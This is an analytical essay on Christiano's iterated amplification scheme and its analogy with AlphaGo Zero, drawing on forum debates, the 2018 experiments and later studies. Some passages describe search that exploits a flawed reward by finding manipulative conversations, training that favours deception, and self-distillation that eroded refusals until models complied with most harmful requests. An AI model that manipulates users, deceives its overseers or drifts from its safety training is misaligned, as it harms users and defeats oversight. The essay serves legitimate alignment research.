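The idea goes back at least to December 2014, when Christiano described it as *bootstrapping*. In his example, a person named Hugh rates the actions of an AI system named Arthur and can consult Arthur about each rating. As Arthur improves, so do the ratings it learns from.

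On 23 February 2016, Christiano published ALBA, an explicit training scheme that alternated two steps named amplification and distillation. He treated the first step more fully in *Capability amplification*, published on 2 October 2016. (The copy on the forum LessWrong is dated 20 January 2019, which makes the post look newer than AlphaGo Zero.) *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017 (Christiano, 2017), summarized the loop, in which an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats.

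Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration in May 2017, and DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero that October. Christiano responded on 19 October with *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which called the program a "nice proof-of-concept" of a promising strategy for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano's proposal was also called Iterated Distillation and Amplification by March 2018, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a critique of it that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published (MIRI, 2018).

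The game programs gave Christiano evidence and a clear model, though he did not take the idea from them. His idea came before AlphaGo Zero, so he can't have designed the loop to fit its success, which makes the evidence slightly stronger. But he had not predicted that success in any detail. His amplifier was a person with assistants, and programs had been learning from their own searches since Samuel's draughts player.

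Christiano's view of capability amplification changed over the same period. In October 2016, he judged it less tractable than the other problems he had outlined, and unlikely to be a good research direction for machine learning researchers interested in alignment. A year later, he thought people could already work on amplification that preserves alignment, and suggested building candidate methods directly into AlphaGo Zero's architecture. AlphaGo Zero may have encouraged this change, but it can't fully explain it, because he had already turned from conceptual questions to a practical implementation by March 2017.

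### Amplifying a question-answering system

Christiano counts any mapping from inputs to outputs as a policy, so a system that answers questions has a policy. Capability amplification is the problem of using an original policy $A$ to implement a better one, the amplified policy $A^+$, however much computation this takes. To make the problem concrete, he supposes that $A$ takes one second to run and $A^+$ may take a day. During that day, the process can run any number of copies of $A$, let them exchange messages, and involve people. Even a single copy could answer 86,400 questions one after another.

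His example has a limit of twenty seconds. Someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and $A$ replies that it doesn't know. The person then asks $A$ three other questions:

1. How do you quantify solubility in water? $A$ answers that you measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water.
2. How much table salt dissolves in a litre of water? $A$ answers 360 grams.
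3. How much sugar does? $A$ answers 2 kilograms.

The person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble, and this conclusion is the output of $A^+$. The model already had both figures, and the person contributed the plan and the comparison. Distillation would then train the model to give the conclusion immediately. In the next round, comparing two substances would take one question instead of three, so the same twenty seconds would be enough for a harder task, such as ranking several substances.

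Christiano also describes amplifiers that work without a person. In the simplest, one copy of the model writes a hint for a second copy, which chooses the action. In more elaborate versions, a lead copy sends questions to other copies, those copies create assistants of their own, and all share a memory on which they can run programs.

A model that only imitates a person can still amplify that person, because it works faster and many copies can run at once. Someone planning a client's week could have one copy arrange the meetings while another balances the budget, then use the time saved to combine the results. The expected gain comes from how the work is organised, as in a company whose employees are no cleverer than its manager.

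### How far amplification can reach

The earlier definition of a policy improvement operator compared policies by their average reward from every position. Christiano has no reward to average, so he compares policies by preference, writing $A \succeq B$ if we would be at least as happy with $A$ as with $B$ in any situation that might arise in practice. This comparison has the same form, but people's judgement replaces the reward.

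Preferences don't always determine which policy is better. Policy $A$ might give better medical advice and policy $B$ better legal advice, in which case neither $A \succeq B$ nor $B \succeq A$ holds. In a comment on the post, a reader named Hoagy suggests comparing policies by their average performance over expected situations. That would make more pairs comparable, but it would also let a policy make up for terrible advice in one area with excellent advice in another.

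Christiano measures an amplifier by which policies it can eventually reach. He considers only a class $\mathcal{A}$ of policies that run efficiently, such as all networks with ten layers. The amplified policy $A^+$ is usually too slow to belong to this class. A policy $C$ is *reachable* from $A$ if a chain of policies in the class leads from one to the other,

$$A = B_0,\; B_1,\; \dots,\; B_n = C, \qquad \text{with } B_i^+ \succeq B_{i+1} \text{ at every step.}$$

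Each link goes from one fast policy to another that is no better than the amplified version of the first. The definition therefore allows for losses in distillation.

Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from the trivial policy $\varnothing$, which does nothing. Amplifying $\varnothing$ gives the work of an unassisted person. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah notes in the comments that an efficient amplifier that worked on any weak policy could start from a network with random weights and solve the problem by repetition. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, although search did not reach perfect play.

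Another commenter, Chris Leong, objects that a chain may exist without anyone being able to find it. A worse policy can amplify better than a good one, so the chain may pass through policies that look worse than their predecessors. Nim supports this objection, since its perfect strategy has a short description but ordinary self-play on seven heaps did not find it.

An *obstruction* is a division of the class of policies into a lower part and an upper part such that no policy in the lower part, once amplified, is as good as any policy in the upper part. Christiano constructs one from a random function encoded in a person's brain. The only way to find the function's value for a string of 0s and 1s is to give the person the string, one digit per second, and see whether they reply 0 or 1. If amplification lasts $N$ seconds, nobody can enter a string of $N+1$ digits. Further rounds don't help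 a policy that knows only the replies to short strings, because those replies carry no information about the replies to longer ones.

This obstruction is harmless if the replies are random digits. It would matter if the function encoded something useful, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a competing system with this knowledge would do better.

A more natural candidate is writing a very good textbook on general relativity. Suppose each copy of the person has never encountered calculus and works for one day. Possibly no copy could learn enough in that time to understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, which would still have to write correct sentences together. Christiano considers this a hard problem. AlphaGo Zero avoids a version of it because its network receives the whole board and its recent history at every call, so it never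 has to judge a position from a fragment.

The first amplification of $\varnothing$ is one person working alone for a day. If each person can put ten questions to the previous policy, the second amplification is equivalent to 11 people and the third to 111. Each policy in this sequence is a way of organising copies of one person. Under some technical assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point that Christiano calls $\Omega$. Nobody could run $\Omega$, but no amount of further amplification will reach a policy that can do something $\Omega$ can't.

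### The two loops side by side

In the 2017 post, Christiano compares AlphaGo Zero's network to $A$ and its tree search to the amplifier. In both cases, the fast policy learns to reproduce the results of the slow process built around it.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | A network that gives move probabilities and predicts the result | A model that answers questions or chooses actions |
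| Amplifier | Monte Carlo tree search with 1,600 simulations | A person who divides a task among copies of the model and combines their answers |
| Distillation step | The network learns the search's visit shares and the results of games | The model learns to predict the amplified system's answers, or to earn a reward based on its judgements |
| Source of the objective | The rules of Go, which score every finished game | The person's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers |
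| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights with a person answering alone, or a model that already imitates a person |
| Fixed point | A network whose choices search no longer changes | A model whose answers no longer change when a person consults copies of it; in the ideal case, $\Omega$ |

The most obvious difference is the amplifier. AlphaGo Zero uses tree search, an algorithm that provably improves a policy under stated conditions. Christiano's amplifier relies on people, and nobody has a comparable theorem about them. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, a critical forum post about ALBA, argues that such a proof would require a model of people as reasoners with limited computation, and that no existing model is adequate. Christiano replies that he expects to manage with more abstract concepts, such as how strongly a system optimises. He agrees that there won't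 be a formal argument, and aims instead for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions that are supported by very good evidence. An empirical precedent therefore matters more to his proposal than it would if there were a proof.

AlphaGo Zero's search and Christiano's amplification both build a tree. The branches in Go lead to later positions and eventually to finished games, whereas Christiano's scheme divides a question into easier ones until a person can answer them alone. Charlie Steiner at first took the 2017 post to mean that a question-answering system would search through its own predictions, and doubted that this would achieve much. In the comments on the forum copy, Steiner then realised that the tree consists of tasks divided into smaller tasks, which made the analogy "a lot tighter".

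In Go, someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random, so the rules supply a signal however weak the network is. Amplification has no equivalent result when a question is divided badly. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggests that amplification also has an anchor, because at some point the person has no model left to consult. Steiner accepts this for the training data but still sees a difference during the amplification itself. Christiano agrees that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification, and more likely to be stable.

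Self-play is less important to the comparison than it may appear, so the board-game results can be relevant to question answering even though it involves no opponent. Christiano has pointed out that expert iteration and self-play are separate ideas, which came together because the first systems happened to play board games. He cites MuZero, which uses the same framework on single-player games. But self-play did solve a practical problem by supplying an endless series of positions at about the right difficulty, whereas in iterated amplification someone has to choose the training questions.

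The loops can also differ in the final system they produce. In the 2017 post, Christiano has the system act through the amplifier, just as AlphaGo Zero plays with search. In the version that he, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a year later, the final system is the fast model alone. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was more than 2,000 Elo points weaker than the full program with search. If a distilled model loses a comparable amount on other tasks, anyone who wants the quality of the amplified system will have to keep running the amplifier.

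### The rollouts that AlphaGo Zero did not use

Christiano's post seems to describe AlphaGo Zero incorrectly. He first identifies $A$ with the network's move probabilities, then says that, more precisely, $A$ is the pair $(p, v)$ and the amplifier is tree search plus "a rollout to see who wins". But AlphaGo Zero's search did not use rollouts, which are fast games played out to evaluate a position. The earlier AlphaGo did use them, and DeepMind listed their removal among the main changes in AlphaGo Zero.

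A reader later pointed this out on the forum and also criticised the summary of training. The post introduces the two learned functions and then says that "once we have these two functions" the program searches with them. This could suggest that DeepMind trained the network first and added search afterwards, as it had with the policy network of the original AlphaGo. The next sentences correct that impression by describing a network trained towards a target that keeps improving.

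Christiano may have used "rollout" to mean a complete training game. In training, $p$ learns from the better move probabilities that tree search produces, and $v$ learns to predict the result of the completed game. His description would then be correct, although the term is easy to confuse with DeepMind's. The critic considered this interpretation and rejected it because the sentence describes the amplifier, but it would explain why Christiano mentions rollouts only when he adds $v$ to the pair.

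The post's argument holds on either reading, since it requires only that a slow process built from a fast policy makes better decisions than the policy alone, and that the policy learns from them. The correct description makes AlphaGo Zero a little more like iterated amplification. Rollouts would end every simulation in a result determined by the rules, but most of AlphaGo Zero's simulations end in the network's own estimate. The search therefore combines many fallible judgements, as a person does when consulting copies of a model. AlphaGo Zero still had finished games to correct those judgements during training, and Christiano's scheme has no equivalent.

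### Training without an external objective

Christiano says the difference in grounding partly motivated the experiments in his 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei. They wanted to know whether the loop could remain stable and learn efficiently without an outside score to correct it.

Christiano and colleagues call the person $H$ and the model $X$, and write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the person working with several copies of the model. To answer a question, $H$ asks $X$ a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then gives a final answer. $X$ learns to predict that answer from the question alone. At first, the copies reply with nonsense, so $X$ can learn to answer only the questions that $H$ can answer without help. $H$ can then use $X$'s answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, and $X$ gradually learns to answer more questions.

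$X$ gets no external feedback on whether a final answer is right. Instead, the person defines a good answer by how they divide the question and combine the replies. For example, someone comparing two transit systems might ask about their usefulness, cost and risks, and decide how much each should count. That decision is a value judgement, which the model is supposed to learn along with the facts. The researchers note that if an external measure of quality existed, an AI system could search for whatever predictor scored best, and nobody would have to propose a decomposition.

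A person would be too slow to answer enough questions for training, so a second model, $H'$, learns to imitate $H$. Four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ answers some questions with the help of $X$, and the program records each subquestion and final answer that $H$ chooses.
2. $H'$ learns to predict those choices.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers many more questions with the help of $X$.
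4. $X$ learns to give the answers from the third process directly.

In the experiments, $H$ was not a person either. It was a hand-written algorithm that divided each question in a fixed way. The researchers chose five tasks for which such an algorithm is easy to write:

| Task | Example of a question | How the algorithm divides it | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after $k$ rounds of the same reshuffling? | Find where half the rounds take it, then apply half the rounds again; add one round if $k$ is odd | 7,000 |
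| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
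| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

The first task shows how answers build on one another. Suppose a reshuffling moves the item in place 1 to place 4, and sends 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 3, and 3 to 6. To find where the item that began in place 1 is after five rounds, the algorithm splits the question into three smaller ones, each starting from the previous answer. Two rounds take the item from 1 to 2, two more take it from 2 to 3, and one more takes it from 3 to 6. If $X$ can already answer questions about two and three rounds, it can learn to answer those about four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

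The shortest-path task is closer to expert iteration because the algorithm must find a good first step as well as divide the question, and the model initially suggests steps at random. The algorithm takes one suggestion from $X$ and compares it with either a second suggestion or a random neighbouring point. If both are valid steps, it uses $X$ to estimate their distances to the destination and keeps the closer one. (The paper's listing measures these distances from one of the two candidates instead, which is evidently a mistake.) This is a small policy improvement operator. The suggested step serves as a policy, the estimated distance serves as a value function, and the random neighbour provides exploration. Christiano and colleagues describe both expert iteration and their own method as analogues of dynamic programming, the kind of backward calculation that solves noughts and crosses, with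 networks in place of tables.

### How the 2018 experiments turned out

The researchers compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, which trains the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. The researchers had not expected it to be faster. They aimed to come close to supervised learning without training on the correct answers.

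This was far from certain, because errors can accumulate when each answer depends on earlier ones. In permutation powering, an answer for 32 to 63 rounds is five levels above the basic facts. Suppose $X$ introduced a new error in 1% of the answers it learned at each level, and any error made the answers that depended on it wrong. A top-level answer would depend on 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 learned answers, so it would be right only about $0.99^{31}$, or 73%, of the time.

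The experiments do show some loss of accuracy from level to level, but it stayed small enough for learning to continue. $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was one level below. As precautions, the researchers increased the size of the problems from 8 to 64 only as $X$ reached 85% accuracy at predicting its training answers, and they had the amplifier use an average of recent versions of $X$ instead of the latest one. Supervised learning needed the same gradual increase in problem size to learn in a reasonable time.

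Amplification required far less expert effort than supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the decomposing algorithm, depending on the task, and the models generated the rest of the training data. Learning to halve a number of rounds is much easier than learning where 63 rounds take every item. Christiano and colleagues expect amplification to keep this advantage on realistic tasks, though with many more queries.

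Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question. Producing an answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both $X$ and $H'$, and the program trained on each answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing an answer took roughly as much computation as learning from it. Christiano had hoped for less overhead. In March 2017, he gave the example of an amplified system that uses 1,000 times as much computation as the model but is called only once for every 10,000 calls to the model during training, which would add only 10%. Overhead that low requires the model to learn a reward function from these rare calls, which was not part of the 2018 experiments.

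These results address part of Steiner's worry by showing that a loop of this kind can work without a final result to correct it, even though its training target keeps moving. But the experiments had other sources of truth. Whenever the decomposing algorithm needed a basic fact, such as where one round takes an item, the program supplied the correct answer instead of querying $X$. The algorithm's method of combining answers was also sound. For permutation powering, applying the algorithm recursively would have given the right answer, only less efficiently. Although the researchers had removed the external score, they had written an exact definition of success into $H$.

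There is no such guarantee when a person divides up a real problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real tasks into useful parts, or whether a model could learn to imitate the messy way they would do it. If a person consistently omitted an important consideration, $H'$ would learn to omit it too, and there would be no game result to reveal the mistake, as there is in AlphaGo Zero.

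To argue that people will manage, they draw an analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees in some respects, because they have no careers to protect, can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel, and don't have to work efficiently. The researchers suggest that ten copies that together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. That is true only if distillation preserves some of the improvement. The margin was much larger in the Hex and Go programs, where search made the networks hundreds or thousands of Elo points stronger.

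The researchers also chose tasks whose answers a computer could check, because otherwise they could not have measured how well the method worked. Supervised learning could therefore solve every task in the experiment, but the method is intended for tasks that supervised learning can't solve. On those tasks there would be no supervised learning curve to compare with, and a model that had settled on plausible but wrong answers might look much like one that had succeeded.

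Finally, the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion the amplifier will ask. If $X$ never practises estimating construction costs, its answers about them won't help anyone compare two transit systems. In the five tasks, the subquestions were smaller versions of the original questions, so the researchers could write down a suitable mixture in advance. For an open-ended task, they leave this choice to the system's designer, who would have to anticipate what a person working with a much more capable model will want to ask.

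## Does the analogy carry over to alignment?

Christiano wants more from the loop than capability. He hopes that a system can become far more competent while still trying to do what people want. The 2018 experiments did not test this, because their amplifier was correct by design. In this argument, alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and capability concerns how well it does it. The case for iterated amplification then has four steps:

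1. The starting policy is close enough to aligned.
2. Amplification makes an aligned policy more capable without adding optimisation towards some other goal.
3. Distillation keeps both properties well enough for the next round.
4. Repeating the two operations therefore yields a system that is very capable and still aligned.

This is a mathematical induction, with step 1 as the base case. It would hold for any number of rounds if its premises were exact, but "close enough" and "well enough" allow small losses that might add up.

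The argument is attractive because it does not involve a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs one, and *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* identifies the lack of a reward that faithfully tracks what people care about as a key source of safety concerns. Christiano proposes finding an improvement procedure that preserves alignment and repeating it until it produces no further change.

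### A policy that already wants the right thing

AlphaGo Zero doesn't support the first premise. It started from random weights, and a random network isn't trying to win at Go or do anything else. It learned to play for wins because every finished game had a winner and training moved the network towards whatever produced wins. Christiano, by contrast, asks for a starting policy that already "wants" to be aligned, in some sense, and expects longer thinking to refine that aim, not supply it.

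The obvious candidate is a person, or a model that imitates one. The 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2* explains why language models might qualify. They get most of their competence from imitating human text, and people who act kindly in that text are usually not planning a later betrayal. The essay illustrates the role of imitation with invented probabilities of producing a hard mathematical proof. A random network might succeed with probability $10^{-50}$, a network trained on text with probability 0.1%, and the same network after reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Imitation then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 powers of ten of improvement.

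The essay also predicts that this advantage won't last, because a future kind of AI will be more like MuZero than like today's language models and will get its aims entirely from a reward function. Such a system would fail the first premise from the start. This is a forecast about systems that nobody has built, but even now, the more a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the less reason its origin in human text gives us to trust its aims.

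A model that trains repeatedly on its own judgements can sometimes recover from a poor start. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the starting model's influence fades exponentially during this training. But the theorem is about progress towards the optimum of a mathematical objective, and people could still have reason to dislike that optimum.

### Tree search and thinking longer

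AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence for half of the second premise. It shows that an amplifier can add a great deal of capability and that the gain can survive being copied into a network. The other half is that the amplifier preserves alignment. Christiano writes that AlphaGo Zero's amplifier, Monte Carlo tree search, would not do this if aimed at a simple goal in the real world, but that "think longer" might.

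A commenter named Ofer explains why under the forum copy of the post. Tree search maximises a measure of success that a computer can calculate, and if that measure is slightly wrong, a strong enough search will exploit the error. If the reward is user-reported satisfaction, as in the opening section, a shallow search might only find better answers, but a search through millions of possible conversations would also find manipulative ones. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is the whole objective.

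Thinking longer does not introduce a separate measure that could be exploited. A person with an extra day can notice that a plan has a bad side effect, or that the original request was a mistake. Christiano says only that thinking longer "might" preserve alignment, and whether it does depends on how the extra thinking is organised.

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky objects to how amplification organises the copies. He compares it to the philosopher John Searle's example of a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole answers questions in Chinese, but the person understands none of them and, Yudkowsky adds, couldn't use the room to order a favourite dish. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning copies could each handle a fragment of a problem that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not influence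 the result.

Christiano replies that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so the task is to combine agents in ways that add capability without adding such pressures. He says he isn't relying on aligned parts to make an aligned whole. He agrees that aligned agents can collectively carry out misaligned optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do. The two men disagree about how far people can break up difficult thinking without using a process that nobody involved understands. Christiano wanted to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

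The second premise is therefore a requirement for a good amplifier. AlphaGo Zero can't show that any amplifier meets it, because its own amplifier is the kind Christiano excludes.

*Foom & Doom 2* restates the worry for language models, arguing that training that rewards success at a task favours whatever methods succeed, including deception. Developers therefore give up some alignment in exchange for competence. Better-designed tasks and AI-assisted supervision could reduce how much alignment is lost for a given gain in competence, but the author doubts that they could eliminate the loss, and expects AI-assisted supervision to help little with the MuZero-like systems in the forecast.

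### A Go player with no outside measure

Yudkowsky argues that AlphaGo stays aligned because of the "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the search, the exact rule that determines who won. In AlphaGo Zero, that rule scores finished games but not most simulations. His objection still holds, though, because the result comes from outside the network.

To show what happens without it, Yudkowsky imagines a recurrent network that plays Go. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can run for any number of iterations before choosing a move. Suppose that more iterations give somewhat better moves. A naive amplifier could then proceed as follows:

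1. Run the network for 100 iterations from a position and record its internal state.
2. Train a second network to produce that state immediately.
3. Start the recurrent network from the second network's output and run it for another 200 iterations.
4. Train the second network to produce the new state, and repeat.

A defender of the naive amplifier says that the original network was trying to win at Go, so the amplified one will too. Yudkowsky supposes that the network can't get arbitrarily better by running longer. After some point, further iterations only bring it closer to the evaluations it would eventually settle on, and nothing in the procedure checks whether those evaluations are good.

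For example, suppose the true value of a position is −0.5, the network's first estimate is 0.1, and each iteration moves the estimate halfway towards 0.6. The estimates run 0.1, 0.35, 0.475 and so on. After the first round of copying, the network starts at practically 0.6, and another 200 iterations leave it there. It now reaches the wrong answer much faster. In other positions, the value the estimates settle on might be better than the first estimate, so the program could well improve for a while before it stopped improving.

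Yudkowsky concludes that amplification can succeed only if the thing it amplifies would become very smart if it could run for arbitrarily long. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he thinks people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time.

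That reply sets a lower standard than Go does, since "good enough" need not mean optimal. People, unlike the imagined network, can also look for contradictions in their own reasoning and change their methods when they find one. Still, the reply assumes several things that AlphaGo Zero can't support.

The analogy assumes that people's conclusions eventually stop changing, and that the conclusions they reach are good. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this problem in its plan for "amplified oversight". Its example of a hard judgement is deciding how good a move by AlphaGo is. Under the plan, AI systems would help people with such judgements, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, so that the person only has to judge easier questions. But it warns that people may be systematically biased even on fairly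 simple questions. More rounds would then reproduce the bias. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which persists even when it searches for longer, is a small example of this kind of shared error.

The reply also assumes that short contributions can add up to long thought. Yudkowsky grants that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the proposal, each copy gets about a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. He doubts that any number of people of modest ability, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

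Finally, the third premise comes up again, because a trained model has to stand in for the people and must learn their ability to notice mistakes as well as their answers.

Steiner's point that someone wins even a badly played game, and Christiano's concession that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded", bear on step 4 of the argument. The program's 40-day run is excellent evidence that repetition can keep producing gains, but every game in it supplied a result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly states that self-improvement in language models is most powerful where a program can verify answers easily, as in code and mathematics, and that repeated self-distillation with no new source of data can bring gains only up to a point.

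### Misaligned play within Go

A Go program has something like aims as well as capabilities, which is easy to miss because people normally judge it only on its ability to win. AlexMennen (2018) separates the two in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*. An aligned but incapable player tries to win but loses, while a capable but misaligned player is very good at steering games towards something other than winning. One could build the misaligned player by giving tree search a value network that rates positions arbitrarily.

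AlphaGo Zero can slip into this condition briefly when its network overrates a bad position, until finished games correct the value.

The three-move search from the earlier section can illustrate both points. The network gave moves A, B and C priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of −0.2, +0.5 and 0. Suppose this time that B's true value is −0.5, so a player who chooses it loses three games in four. The other two values are correct, which makes C the best move.

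The first search runs as before, because it depends only on the network's outputs, and B gets eight of the ten visits. Suppose the network learns each search's visit shares perfectly. From the second search on, the program also mixes in the random noise from the earlier example (0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, at a weight of one quarter), so that C has a chance of being visited. One version of the loop receives no game results, while in the other, the games played after the first search correct B's value to −0.5.

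| Policy | Without results: A, B, C | Value the network expects | True value | With results: A, B, C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.04 | −0.24 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.24 |
| After one search | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.36 | −0.44 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | −0.44 |
| After two | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.19 |
| After three | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | −0.07 |

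When the network is trained without game results, its estimate of its own play rises from −0.04 to 0.50 while its play gets steadily worse. Anyone who saw only the estimates would think the training was working. When game results are included, play worsens by the same amount in the first round, but after two more rounds it is better than it was at the start.

AlexMennen generalizes from this that tree search raises both capability and alignment, copying lowers both a little, and the program works because the gains from search outweigh the losses from copying. In iterated amplification, the human overseer is supposed to make amplification restore alignment in the same way. Distillation then only has to avoid causing problems that the next amplification won't correct.

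This is a more forgiving version of the third premise, and a simple model shows how much it would help. Let $e_n$ be the share of decisions in which the model pursues the wrong aim after round $n$. Amplification removes a fraction $c$ of these errors, and distillation adds new ones at a rate $d$:

$$e_{n+1} = (1-c)\,e_n + d$$

If copying adds $d$ to the error rate each round and the overseer removes a fraction $c$ of all errors, the error rate levels off at $d/c$ for any $c$ above zero. When copying adds 2 percentage points per round, the rate settles at 4% if the overseer removes half of all errors each round, and at 20% if it removes a tenth. If the overseer removes none, a model that starts with no errors reaches 40% after 20 rounds.

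But $c$ probably varies from one error to another. Suppose a tenth of the new errors are of a kind the overseer can't recognise. These build up by 0.2 percentage points per round however good the overseer is at catching the rest, and after 50 rounds they affect 10% of decisions. Go has almost no errors of this kind, at least in positions the program reaches, because the rules determine the score without anyone having to understand the game.

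The account also overstates what search does. In the example, the first search made play worse, and finished games corrected the error. A real search can sometimes correct a value by itself, if it reaches later positions that the network evaluates correctly. AlphaGo Zero trains its value function on the results of finished games in the same step that copies the search's choices. So its distillation step loses alignment, but is also where much of the correction happens. In Christiano's basic scheme, distillation only copies, and all the correction has to come from the person.

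The human overseer is also a weaker check on errors than the rules of Go. When a network overrates a move, the rule that decides who won is unaffected, but the overseer has to use a model's own answers to work out whether the model has drifted.

### Copying aims as well as answers

Alignment may suffer when the copy is imperfect. Yudkowsky thinks an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and calls this the most interesting idea in the proposal. But he expects exact imitation to be harder than superior ability. For example, he thinks it is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, the great nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's own. The network that DeepMind trained on human games fits this view, since it predicted barely more than half of professionals' moves.

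Whether an inexact copy is acceptable depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a model that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less clever. He would have no confidence in a model that merely passed for human under questioning, because it could differ in any way that people fail to detect. Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and doesn't rely on it. He wants any copying errors to make the model less competent rather than give it harmful aims, and he wants a smarter amplified system to inspect the weaker model for signs of trouble. AlphaGo Zero shows that a loop can work with copies far less competent than their teacher, but it can't show that copies trained on other tasks will lose only competence.

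Two studies from 2026 suggest reasons for caution. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how networks absorb a slow procedure into their weights, and gives AlphaGo Zero as an example. One of its tasks is to keep a running total that wraps round to zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. A transformer first learns to write out every intermediate total. Training then removes these steps one at a time, until the model gives the final total directly. As a model absorbed more steps, its accuracy fell on lists of numbers that were drawn differently from the training lists and had biased sums. The fast version can rely on a shortcut that matches the slow procedure on ordinary inputs but gives different answers on others.

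This is a loss of competence rather than alignment, but it shows that close agreement in training is weak evidence of agreement in new situations, where a capable system's aims would matter most.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) measured a safety property directly. They took language models that refuse harmful requests and gave them a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Each model then learned to respond without the cue as it would have responded with it, and the updated model became the teacher for the next round. Training used only 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely.

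The researchers then tested the models on 440 other unsafe requests. With "Excellent" as the cue and the teacher's own responses as training text, one model's compliance rate rose from 26% to 94%, and another's from 31% to 97%. Their performance on mathematics and following instructions stayed intact. A control cue that told the model not to help did not have this effect. When a simulated user gave positive feedback and praised refusals, compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger models.

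This is surprising because the harmless cues did not make the original models less safe. The first teacher was at least as safe as its student, and the loop still drifted. Ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the drift either.

The experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's recurrent network than to Christiano's proposal. A cue like "I like Owls" adds no competence, and nobody in the loop looks for errors and corrects them, so $c$ is zero in the simple model above. The published figures also come from the point in training where the harm scores peaked, and training on randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause the problem, though training on specially selected ones did. Even so, the results count against assuming that distillation errors will be small or harmless by default. The drift in these models was fast, and an overseer would have to counteract it.

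### The price of a safe distillation step

Ofer considers safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. Ofer writes that an arbitrary supervised learning step is not safe and asks whether anyone is working on the problem. Another commenter, Wei Dai, points to Christiano's work on worst-case performance, which relies on adversarial training, verification and transparency. Ofer accepts that these techniques could produce aligned systems but doubts that the systems could compete with those of developers who don't restrict themselves this way.

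Ofer quantifies this doubt by supposing that OpenAI could build a generally capable AI agent in some number of years on a fixed budget, and estimating how long an aligned one would take using iterated amplification. The estimate assumes that distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe. Ofer gives a 5% chance that twice the time would be enough, a 30% chance that ten times would be, and a 60% chance that a hundred times would be.

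These numbers are Ofer's personal judgement, and Ofer admits to knowing of no strong evidence either way. Ofer reasons that an unrestricted search over possible models will probably find something better than a search confined to models that people can trust. Wei Dai has a similar intuition, that optimising for efficiency alone will yield more efficiency than optimising for efficiency and safety together. But Dai also wonders whether to defer to people like Christiano, who have thought about the details and are more hopeful. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

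AlphaGo Zero provides no evidence about how many extra resources alignment would require, because DeepMind let training choose any weights that reduced the loss. The attempts to repair KataGo are more relevant. They used adversarial training, which took few resources for each known attack but did not stop new ones. Partial protection may therefore require few extra resources, while the reliability that Christiano needs still requires many.

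Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach, but expected it to need help from governments, perhaps including limits on who can buy enormous amounts of computing power. Christiano wrote in the same thread that he normally put the probability that things would be fine without any coordination at about 50%, and Dai asked what he meant by "fine".

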